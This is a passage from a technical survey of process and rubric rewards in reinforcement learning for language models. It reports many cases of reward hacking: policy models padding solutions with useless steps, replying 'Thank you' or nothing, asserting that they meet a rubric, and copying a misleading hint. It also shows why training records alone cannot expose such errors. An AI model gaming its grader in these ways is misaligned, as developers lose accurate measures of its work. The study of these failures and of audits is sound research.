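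In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues had already run PPO with a reward from their PRM after every step, which raised Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. The baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning, so these gains do not separate the effect of step rewards from the effect of training.

A fixed PRM also becomes less reliable as the policy model learns, because the policy's solutions look less and less like those the PRM was trained on and drift towards whatever the PRM overrates. The PRM therefore needs regular retraining on new solutions with step labels. People are too slow to provide these labels, and Cui and colleagues estimate that labelling steps by sampling continuations takes about ten times as many samples as generating the solutions.

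### PRIME: step rewards learned from final answers

Cui and colleagues avoid step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, uses a reward model that is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and compares it with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for a whole solution $y$ is

$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss on final-answer labels, so it pushes $r_\phi(y)$ up for correct solutions and down for incorrect ones. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token:

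$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

Each term is the reward for its token. Suppose that after "50 ÷ 5 =" the reference model gives "10" a probability of 0.6 and "12" a probability of 0.1, and that training the reward model on graded solutions has moved these to 0.9 and 0.02. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the experiments, the reward is 0.02 for writing "10" and −0.08 for writing "12". The reward for "12" is negative because graded solutions containing it tended to fail, even though nobody marked the division itself as right or wrong.

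The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which tested such reward models on best-of-N selection and found that adding step labels to their training brought no further improvement. PRIME puts one inside the training loop. In each round:

1. The policy model writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a rule-based checker grades them.
2. The method drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy model.
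3. The reward model scores every token and then learns from the new grades.
4. The policy model learns from the token rewards and the checker's verdicts together.

PRIME's policy model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a short round of fine-tuning, and copies of it served as the initial reward model and the reference model. After 240 steps of PRIME training, the policy model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% after the same training with final-answer rewards alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 592 steps, it reached 43.9%. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531 with final-answer rewards alone, because PRIME also trains the reward model. But PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time.

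Updating the reward model was essential. When Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 additional solutions and froze it, it began well but became steadily worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones as the policy model changed. Reward models that kept learning improved. The specially trained model was also a worse starting point than a plain copy of the policy model, perhaps because it had learned from other models' solutions.

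### Why DeepSeek gave up on process rewards

DeepSeek's researchers, by contrast, tried PRMs early in the development of DeepSeek-R1 and abandoned them, as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that retraining it complicates the whole procedure. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reward hacking with a learned reward for helpfulness too, along with worse performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

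A policy model can hack any learned reward, so only the difficulty with steps is specific to process rewards. PRIME answers part of the objection by scoring tokens instead of steps and by retraining its reward model without step labels, but it still relies on a checker.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows the kind of hacking that DeepSeek's researchers had in mind. The team added the average step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to the checker's reward. The policy model began to write long, repetitive solutions full of harmless steps, and ended up less accurate than with GRPO alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.3% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for GRPO alone, and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 15.7%, compared with 23.6%. The PRM came from the Qwen family, so it was probably trained on fewer solutions like the Llama model's.

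Padding works because of how the step scores are combined. The bakery solution with the wrong division had step scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.05 and 0.30. Suppose the policy model adds six true but useless lines, such as "there are 6 trays", each scoring 0.95:

| Combined by | Original solution | With six useless lines |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.30 | 8.00 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 |

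If every step carried a penalty instead, the sum would favour solutions with the fewest steps. Only the minimum stays the same when a model pads its solution with extra steps.

### PURE: credit for the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built a training method on the minimum. In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, and *DeepSeekMath* had used a sum of this kind in a version of GRPO with process rewards. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, instead finds the worst step $w$ in a solution with step scores $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ and gives step $t$ the credit

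$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores,

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i,$$

and then adds up the results as usual. When $T$ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, so existing training code needs no other change.

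The table compares the two kinds of credit on a bakery solution that starts with a plan. The scores are invented and can be negative, as in PURE. The credits leave out the comparison with other solutions.

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Worst-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the number of bags, then multiply by the price | 0.9 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 6 × 15 = 90 rolls | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 90 − 40 = 50 rolls left | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
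| 50 ÷ 5 = 12 bags | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 12 × 3 = 36 dollars | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Summed credit rewards the plan most and discourages even the correct subtraction. A policy model trained on many such solutions will plan and never calculate. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen in their training run. In one solution, three introductory steps all received positive credit, and the six steps that worked through the problem all received negative credit.

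Worst-step credit discourages every step up to the mistake, including the sound ones, much as GRPO does after a wrong answer. This loses some of the precision that made step rewards attractive. But a solution cannot build up a large reward through length or padding, and training can use problems without known answers.

The experiments used about 8,000 MATH problems and a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed credit, the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with worst-step credit. For the last column, the PRM scored solutions to all the problems, and a checker also graded solutions to a random tenth of the problems.

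| Policy model | Before training | Checker only | PRM only | PRM and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The runs with a PRM also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy of training with the checker alone. The combined method's 53.3% average depends heavily on AMC 2023, a set of only 40 problems, where it scored 82.5%, compared with 60.0% for the checker alone. On the other four benchmarks, the two differ by only 0.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain is spread more evenly across benchmarks. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which somewhat inflates every method's scores.

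Worst-step credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. With the PRM as the only reward, training failed at around step 270, when the policy model began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores text from left to right, without information about whether more will follow, so it gives a harmless opening line a high score. In another version, comparing solutions with one another penalised those with more steps, and the policy model learned to write the whole solution as a single step. Providing known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to stop the empty replies.

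A checker can also reward bad solutions if their final answers are correct. In one run with doubled process rewards, the policy model produced some very long, repetitive solutions that happened to end with the right answer. The checker accepted them, the PRM did not penalize them, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

### The same comparison at equal cost

Both PRIME and PURE learn more per training step. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether this is the right measure, since a step with a dense reward can use far more compute. The researchers trained six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in 1,668 runs, and wrote down their main predictions and comparisons before each study.

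Their main dense reward is based on step values estimated by sampling. Math-Shepherd estimated its labels in the same way, but this method takes new samples for every solution during training. It cuts the solution at five points, samples four continuations from each, and credits each segment with the change in the share of continuations that succeed. If that share rises from 0.5 to 0.75 over a segment, the segment earns 0.25. The method uses no PRM, so it has no learned scorer that could go out of date.

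The drawback is that the twenty continuations use most of the tokens. Each is about half as long as a full solution on average, so together they use as many tokens as ten more solutions, or ten elevenths of the total. Singh and colleagues measured this share at 91%. In their test, 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates of Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO but only 50 with the sampled reward.

At an equal number of updates, the sampled reward led by 1.5 percentage points. At equal tokens, it was 14.3 points behind, and 14.9 behind in twelve further runs with new random seeds. At equal training time, the gap narrowed to 7.8 points, because graphics processors generate continuations in large batches and training does not process them.

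Sampling fewer continuations reduced the deficit but did not eliminate it. The table also includes two versions of a low-compute critic, which predicts success from the policy model's internal activity without sampling continuations. All figures are percentage-point differences from ordinary GRPO.

| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
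| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, crediting each change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, subtracting predicted success from the final reward | +0.7 | −0.7 |

These time comparisons end when the faster method uses up its tokens, which happens early in GRPO's training. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another study with longer solutions and gave four sampled rewards as much time as GRPO needed for its full budget. The version with four continuations was still 3.3 points behind GRPO. The closest two were 1.1 points behind, and the difference could be chance for the one with a single continuation.

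Continuations take compute, and an accurate step reward can evidently make a model worse if training follows it too strongly. In a separate study with a higher learning rate, giving the sampled reward a large weight left the model 12.4 points worse than one trained with GRPO for the same number of updates. The reward still pointed in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy.

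Choosing better problems was a more reliable use of compute. Singh and colleagues predicted the policy model's chance of solving each candidate problem and trained on those closest to one half, where a group of sampled answers is least likely to be all right or all wrong. With the same number of tokens, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 0.8, but it had no clear effect on the other four models that used the same training problems. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of both gains. A lead of a point or two over an untuned baseline is therefore weak evidence for any step reward.

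### How far the result reaches

The dense-reward experiments used small models, short solutions and mathematics with numeric answers. Most solutions were limited to 380 tokens, and 73% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's first attempts hit that limit. Part of the model's learning was therefore learning to finish within the limit, which ordinary GRPO can teach well with many updates that each take little compute. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points. Step rewards should matter most for solutions of many thousands of tokens, but nobody has run the same test on solutions that long.

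Singh and colleagues also did not test PRIME or PURE. They tested a reward similar to PRIME's, computed from the policy model itself, and found that it was unrelated to the direction of improvement. But PRIME's reward model is trained separately, on graded solutions. PRIME also samples no continuations, and the twofold saving that Cui and colleagues claim already includes training time.

Step rewards seem to require a trade-off between compute and reliability. Values sampled from the current policy model stay up to date but use most of the compute budget. A PRM trained once takes little compute to run, but the policy model learns to exploit it. PRIME's reward model falls between the two. Updating it takes little compute, but it has to infer each token's value from the final answers.

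Exact step checks, where they exist, avoid the choice. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, where every problem comes with a worked solution. A program rewarded the policy model for each intermediate result that matched the worked solution and penalized solutions that ran much too long. The model reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when the program checked only the final answer. Such checks take almost no compute, so accounting for it would hardly change the comparison.

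The reasoning did not clearly improve. On 45 questions, 22% of the solutions from step-reward training were logically well formed, against 40% with final-answer rewards, and the step-reward solutions were also further from the reference length. With a mixture of nine parts step reward to one part final-answer reward, 60% were well formed and accuracy was still 61.1%. The opposite mixture reached only 49.3% accuracy, lower than with no step reward. The method also penalises any valid solution that takes a different route from the reference, such as counting the bakery's rolls in bags.

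### Step scores only among correct solutions

Several researchers keep the checker in charge and limit what the step scores can do. Tan and colleagues' method, PAPO, has a language model grade the reasoning in each correct solution as 0, 0.5 or 1. It compares these grades only with those of other correct solutions in the group:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + A_i^{\text{reasoning}},$$

where the second term is 0 for wrong solutions. A wrong solution gains nothing from persuasive writing. When the grades were the only reward, solutions grew longer until accuracy collapsed to 2.4%.

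Suppose three of four solutions are correct, and their reasoning is graded 1, 1 and 0.5. The outcome advantages are 0.58 for each correct solution and −1.73 for the wrong one. The reasoning advantages for the correct solutions are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Adding the two gives 1.28 for each clean solution, −0.84 for the flawed one and −1.73 for the wrong one. PAPO therefore makes a correct solution with a minor flaw less likely, which is a harsh penalty if the grader was mistaken. If all four solutions were correct, GRPO would provide no training signal, while PAPO would still provide one if their grades differed.

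On OlympiadBench, PAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's best score from 46.3% to 51.3%, and it improved 28 of 30 results across five models and six benchmarks. The share of solutions with zero advantage ended at about 44% instead of 69%. Multiplying the grade by the checker's reward gave only 46.7%, because the gap between right and wrong answers outweighs the smaller differences among correct ones. Random grades did worse than GRPO, so keeping advantages away from zero does not by itself explain the gain. However, the comparisons are made at equal training steps, and PAPO adds a grader with 20 billion parameters, about three times the size of the policy model. PAPO also gives each solution a single grade, which does not identify the step that went wrong.

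*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar restriction to the wrong solutions. It shifts their process scores so that they average zero within the group. A wrong solution with better steps then gets a higher reward than other wrong solutions, but the process scores add no reward to wrong solutions on average. This could help with problems that the policy model never solves, for which PAPO provides no training signal.

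### Step scores as a filter

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, uses step scores to select solutions for training, not as rewards for the policy model. It samples more solutions than it needs and keeps the correct ones with the highest average step score. For the wrong solutions, it either picks at random or keeps those with the lowest scores. It then runs ordinary GRPO on the selected solutions. PROF also discards correct solutions with only one step or far too many, which blocks the simplest ways of gaming the average.

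| Policy model | GRPO | Step scores added to reward | Filter on correct solutions | Filter on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering only the correct solutions is the safer choice, since it helped all three models, including the one whose style was missing from the PRM's training data. A much smaller PRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, worked nearly as well for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PROF kept a lead of almost two points when Ye and colleagues counted the compute used for sampling, training and running the PRM. It is one of the few uses of step scores to have passed such a comparison, although their formula for compute is approximate.

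The filter is fairly weak. Before training, Claude judged that 26% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct solutions contained faulty reasoning. Discarding the half of the correct solutions with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the faulty ones, compared with 50% for discarding half at random. After training, 6% of correct test solutions had a flaw with PROF and 8% with GRPO. Since GRPO used only final-answer rewards, most of the improvement in reasoning came without the filter.

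### Cheap scorers that read internal states

A scorer can also save compute by reusing what the policy model has already computed. Singh and colleagues tested a critic that does this with a linear formula, but fitting the formula increased training time by almost a quarter, which cancelled the critic's small gain.

In *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think*, Han, Shan and colleagues (November 2026) score solutions with a small network of about 46 million parameters. The network takes as input the policy model's last-layer activations and attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers first train it to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, then use its scores to adjust the advantages in GRPO or a similar algorithm. They retrain it periodically as the policy model changes.

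Across several algorithms and two small models, coverage with eight samples rose by 2.88 points on average. Single-attempt accuracy improved less. With GRPO, its average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.4% to 34.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 45.5% to 45.7% for the 4-billion-parameter one. The largest gains in coverage were on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so 6.7 points is two problems.

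Among solutions with correct answers, the scores correlated at about 0.4 with a language model's ratings of the reasoning and hardly at all with length, so padding a solution would be a poor way to raise its score. But the network scores each solution as a whole, so every token in it gets the same adjustment.

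## Training against imperfect graders: rubrics and an exact oracle

Most of the training methods above relied on known answers for at least some of their problems. Good answers to a question such as "Why does haemoglobin often fall during pregnancy?" can take many forms, so a program can't check them by matching them to a single known answer. Rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions like this. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written by experts or a language model. A second language model, the grader, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

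Let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader judges that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not, and let the weight $w_k$ be negative for things an answer should avoid. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The first two criteria below are adapted from samples in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The third criterion and the weights are invented.

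| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | With a stock disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass | 5 | yes | yes |
| Advises seeing a healthcare provider | 2 | no | yes |
| Tells the reader to stop taking prescribed iron | −3 | no | no |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The reward can be wrong because the grader makes an error or because the rubric has a gap. For example, the grader might credit the first criterion when an answer states only that blood volume rises. An answer that adds the false claim that a low reading never needs treatment can still get full marks, even from a perfect grader, because no criterion covers that claim.

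### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) and otherwise the same settings. A reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers but took no part in training. Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong grader agreed on 92.1% of the criteria in each subject.

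Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Grader | Wrong share of new credit, medical | Wrong share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

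The weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, while the panel's scores levelled off. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, provided a separate check. On it, the weakly graded policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The strongly graded policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Larger policy models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in wrong credit under the weak grader.

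Part of that rise would happen even without new exploits, because once real improvement stops, most new credits are bound to be mistakes. The panel is also fallible. The strong grader did about as well as the panel members when compared with medical experts' labels, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. The decline on HealthBench is important evidence because it doesn't depend on the panel. However, the researchers ran each setting only once.

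The wrong credits fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

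*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which answers increasingly included statements that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation was missing. Late in training, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric could no longer rank the answers in those groups. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded suspicious answers with a prompt that required the grader to quote supporting text for each criterion. DeepSeek took a related approach for proofs, training a model to check the grader's reasons.

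### Full marks for a worse answer

A better grader cannot fix a gap in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the same model before training. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

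The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became 2.8 times as long. Step rewards encouraged the same padding, but here each addition may earn its own credit.

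The judging instructions probably exaggerate the reversal. Two of the five quality scales, conciseness and relevance, penalise long answers, and judges had to rank a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. But the drop in factual correctness is still a loss for a medical reader. HealthBench scores may not fully reflect this drop, because 76% of the benchmark's weight also rewards answers for including things.

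Another result suggests that training mostly taught the policy model what to mention. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on medical questions, higher than the trained model ever scored without the rubric.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random subset of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the policy model never trains twice on the same rubric. This method can't penalise an error that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, which could fill such gaps.

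### Seven graders compared with an exact oracle

All of these results depend on other language models to define true quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrow task in which a program can compute true quality exactly. An access-control program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, the tool and the destination. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all. The policy model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it.

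A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no feature can be removed without making it insufficient. The oracle, a program that knows the true answer, lists every minimal sufficient set, so it can reward the stated reasons (a process reward) as well as the decision (an outcome reward). The exact process reward is an F1 score. Like the ProcessBench score, it is a harmonic mean, but here it combines precision, the share of named features that belong to some minimal set, with recall, the share of a minimal set that the explanation names. Excessive length or a wrong decision lowers the reward. If three features cause the decision and an explanation names those three plus five others, recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the F1 score is 0.55. A grader that checks only sufficiency would give the same explanation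 a score of 1.

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven degraded graders, each with a defect at one stage. Before training, they measured each grader's selection error, the chance that it picks the worse of two explanations. The 4-billion-parameter policy model scored 0.731 before 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The last column gives its true score on unseen access-control programs after training, with two values where there were two runs.

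| Grader | Defect | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Sufficiency | ignores surplus features | 0.21 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Recall only | ignores surplus features | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Outcome only | checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Random noise, 5% | misreads 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Random noise, 15% | misreads 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.68, 0.65 |
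| Random noise, 30% | misreads 30% of features | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Coarse categories | confuses related features | 0.03 | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Outdated program | lacks one rule | 0.02–0.04 | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model | reads the explanation itself | 0.09 | 0.87 |

The policy model hacked only the sufficiency and recall graders. It learned to pad its explanations. With the sufficiency grader, it named an average of 7.5 features by the end of one run and 8.6 by the end of the other. In the 7.5-feature run, the grader's score on the test set reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67.

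The model stopped learning from the outcome-only grader almost immediately. Nearly every explanation contained the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal, and 137 of the 150 updates had no learning signal.

Random noise slowed learning at 5%, but at higher rates it left the policy model worse than before training, and about as bad as the models that learned to hack the grader. These rates are per feature, so a grader that misreads each of ten features 15% of the time makes at least one mistake on 80% of explanations. Noise was easier to notice than hacking, though, because the grader's own scores were also low. At 30% noise, they averaged about 0.46 late in training, below the true score of 0.64.

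The last three graders did little or no harm, even though some of their scores were far off. The outdated program's scores were more than 0.3 too low by the end. An error that affects every explanation in a group equally cancels out in training, so only errors in the ranking matter.

Across these runs, graders that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrated them, for the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy model. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but its uncertainty range was 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the damage was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. In a further test on real access-control policies, the padding model had the highest F1, 0.78, so even the exact measure did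 not reveal the problem there.

### Why wrong acceptance is more dangerous

A simple example shows how the two kinds of error can differ. Suppose a policy model answers a problem in one of two ways. In 99% of attempts, it works the problem out (answer A). It gets the right result in 60% of these attempts, and the grader judges them all correctly. In the other 1%, it writes answer B, which the grader always misjudges. Let each update multiply the odds of B against A by $e^{r_B - r_A}$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the average rewards for A and B, and $r_A = 0.6$.

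| Updates | B is wrong but accepted: reward, accuracy | B is right but rejected: reward, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.4%, 59.4% | 59.4%, 60.4% |
| 10 | 74.2%, 38.7% | 60.0%, 60.0% |
| 20 | 98.7%, 1.9% | 60.0%, 60.0% |

Training makes the wrongly accepted answer more common, so an error that was rare at first becomes the most common answer. It makes the wrongly rejected answer rarer, and the policy model continues as before. Wrong rejection still holds accuracy back, since a correct grader would have raised it to 98.7% in the second case. But a reward stuck at 60% gives a developer reason to investigate, while the 98.7% reward from wrong acceptance looks like success.

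This argument applies when a grader consistently misjudges one kind of answer, because random errors give the policy model no particular answer to exploit. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on GSM8K in which random false rejections did more harm than random false acceptances, possibly because a model gets most of these easy problems right, so there are more correct answers than wrong ones to misjudge.

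### When accepted errors grow

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a fixed grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the grader accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is $p$, but accuracy is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 10% to 30%, accuracy falls from 45% to 42%.

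Call the correct answers $G$, the accepted errors $H$ and the rejected answers $N$. For each group, let $s$ be the average direction in which the policy model's weights would have to move to make its answers more likely. In idealised training with very small, exact updates, $q$ grows whenever

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct ones. This might happen when a policy model learns to write in a confident, complete style. If the first term is negative, it can stop the errors from growing. The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$, so accepted errors can reinforce themselves as they become more common. In the two-answer example, training changes only how often the model writes B, so the first term is zero and all the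 growth comes from the second.

In Moya and colleagues' simulations, how accuracy changed depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at first. Accuracy improved when 10% were wrong, improved and then declined when 30% were, and declined throughout when 50% were.

### What training records can reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that the records of a training run can't guarantee that a developer will spot wrong answers the grader accepted. Two tasks can share a grader that accepts only right answers in one task but some wrong answers in the other. The rewards are identical, so the answers, updates and final weights follow the same pattern, and no monitor that relies only on these records can tell the tasks apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the records, including a penalty for drifting away from the original model, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without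 risking correct answers.

The records can still provide useful clues. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared their probability under the policy model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write as if it could see the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the weak graders' scores gave no reason to stop training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader to study when hacking begins, and explored an agent that searches training logs for its onset. Such methods may work in practice, but a developer has to test them against some outside measure of quality.

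### Auditing answers and graders

An audit adds the missing information by checking whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to lower the probability of the errors found. They first remove any part of this correction that would change how fast overall acceptance grows. If acceptance grows at the same rate while accepted errors become rarer, more of the accepted answers must be correct. Their proof assumes that the audits cover every accepted error.

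They tested a less complete version on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a misleading hint whose last two digits were right, so copying the hint was enough to pass. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them.

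A quarter was probably enough because there was one obvious trick, which the model already used in about 30% of its answers when training began. Random audits would take longer to find a trick that appears once in 10,000 answers, and real tasks may have many tricks.

Developers can also audit the grader before training. Arunkumar and colleagues did this by measuring selection error on prepared explanations, some accurate and others padded or incomplete. They recommend checking both how often the grader ranks a pair wrongly and whether it tends to overrate answers. Before the audit, they had expected the policy model to hack the language-model grader, because the grader's scores were too high at the start of training. The audit showed that the grader's rankings were mostly right, and the policy model trained with it did about as well as one trained with the exact reward, though in only one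 run.

### Judging work with no answer key

Both kinds of audit need someone who knows the right answer. In some fields the best available standard is expert opinion, and experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

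Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Among revised judgements made with strong confidence, agreement rose to 68%. The benchmark keeps only pairs where a researcher with strong confidence scored the two items at least two points apart out of five. Estimated human accuracy on these 92 pairs is 77%. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so most models were indistinguishable from guessing.

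The human figure is also approximate, because Baig and colleagues often had to combine one person's score for one proposal with a different person's score for the other. Agreement was 83% when they used only pairs in which another researcher had rated both proposals, but there were just 50 of these. The researchers rating the proposals also had only about six minutes for each one before the discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

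If we take the experts' labels as correct, 60% accuracy means a selection error of 40%, higher than that of every degraded grader in the access-control experiment except the one that ignored the reasons altogether. Some of the models' errors were systematic. Changing the order of two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. A policy model trained against such a grader could learn to restate the question persuasively without proposing better research.

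## DeepSeekMath-V2: a written verifier used in training and at test time

Mathematical proofs have no answer key either, but experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid, so a reward model for proofs has a much clearer target than one for research proposals. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the human graders of one large collection of proofs were right 90.4% of the time.

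Checking final answers does not work for proofs. A task such as "show that n² + n is even for every whole number n" states its conclusion in advance, so even a wrong proof can end with the correct conclusion. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct numerical answer. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, trained a model to find the first wrong step in a solution. They used it to examine a widely used training set of DeepSeek-R1 solutions whose makers had checked only the final answers, and estimated that 7.0% of the solutions contained flawed reasoning.

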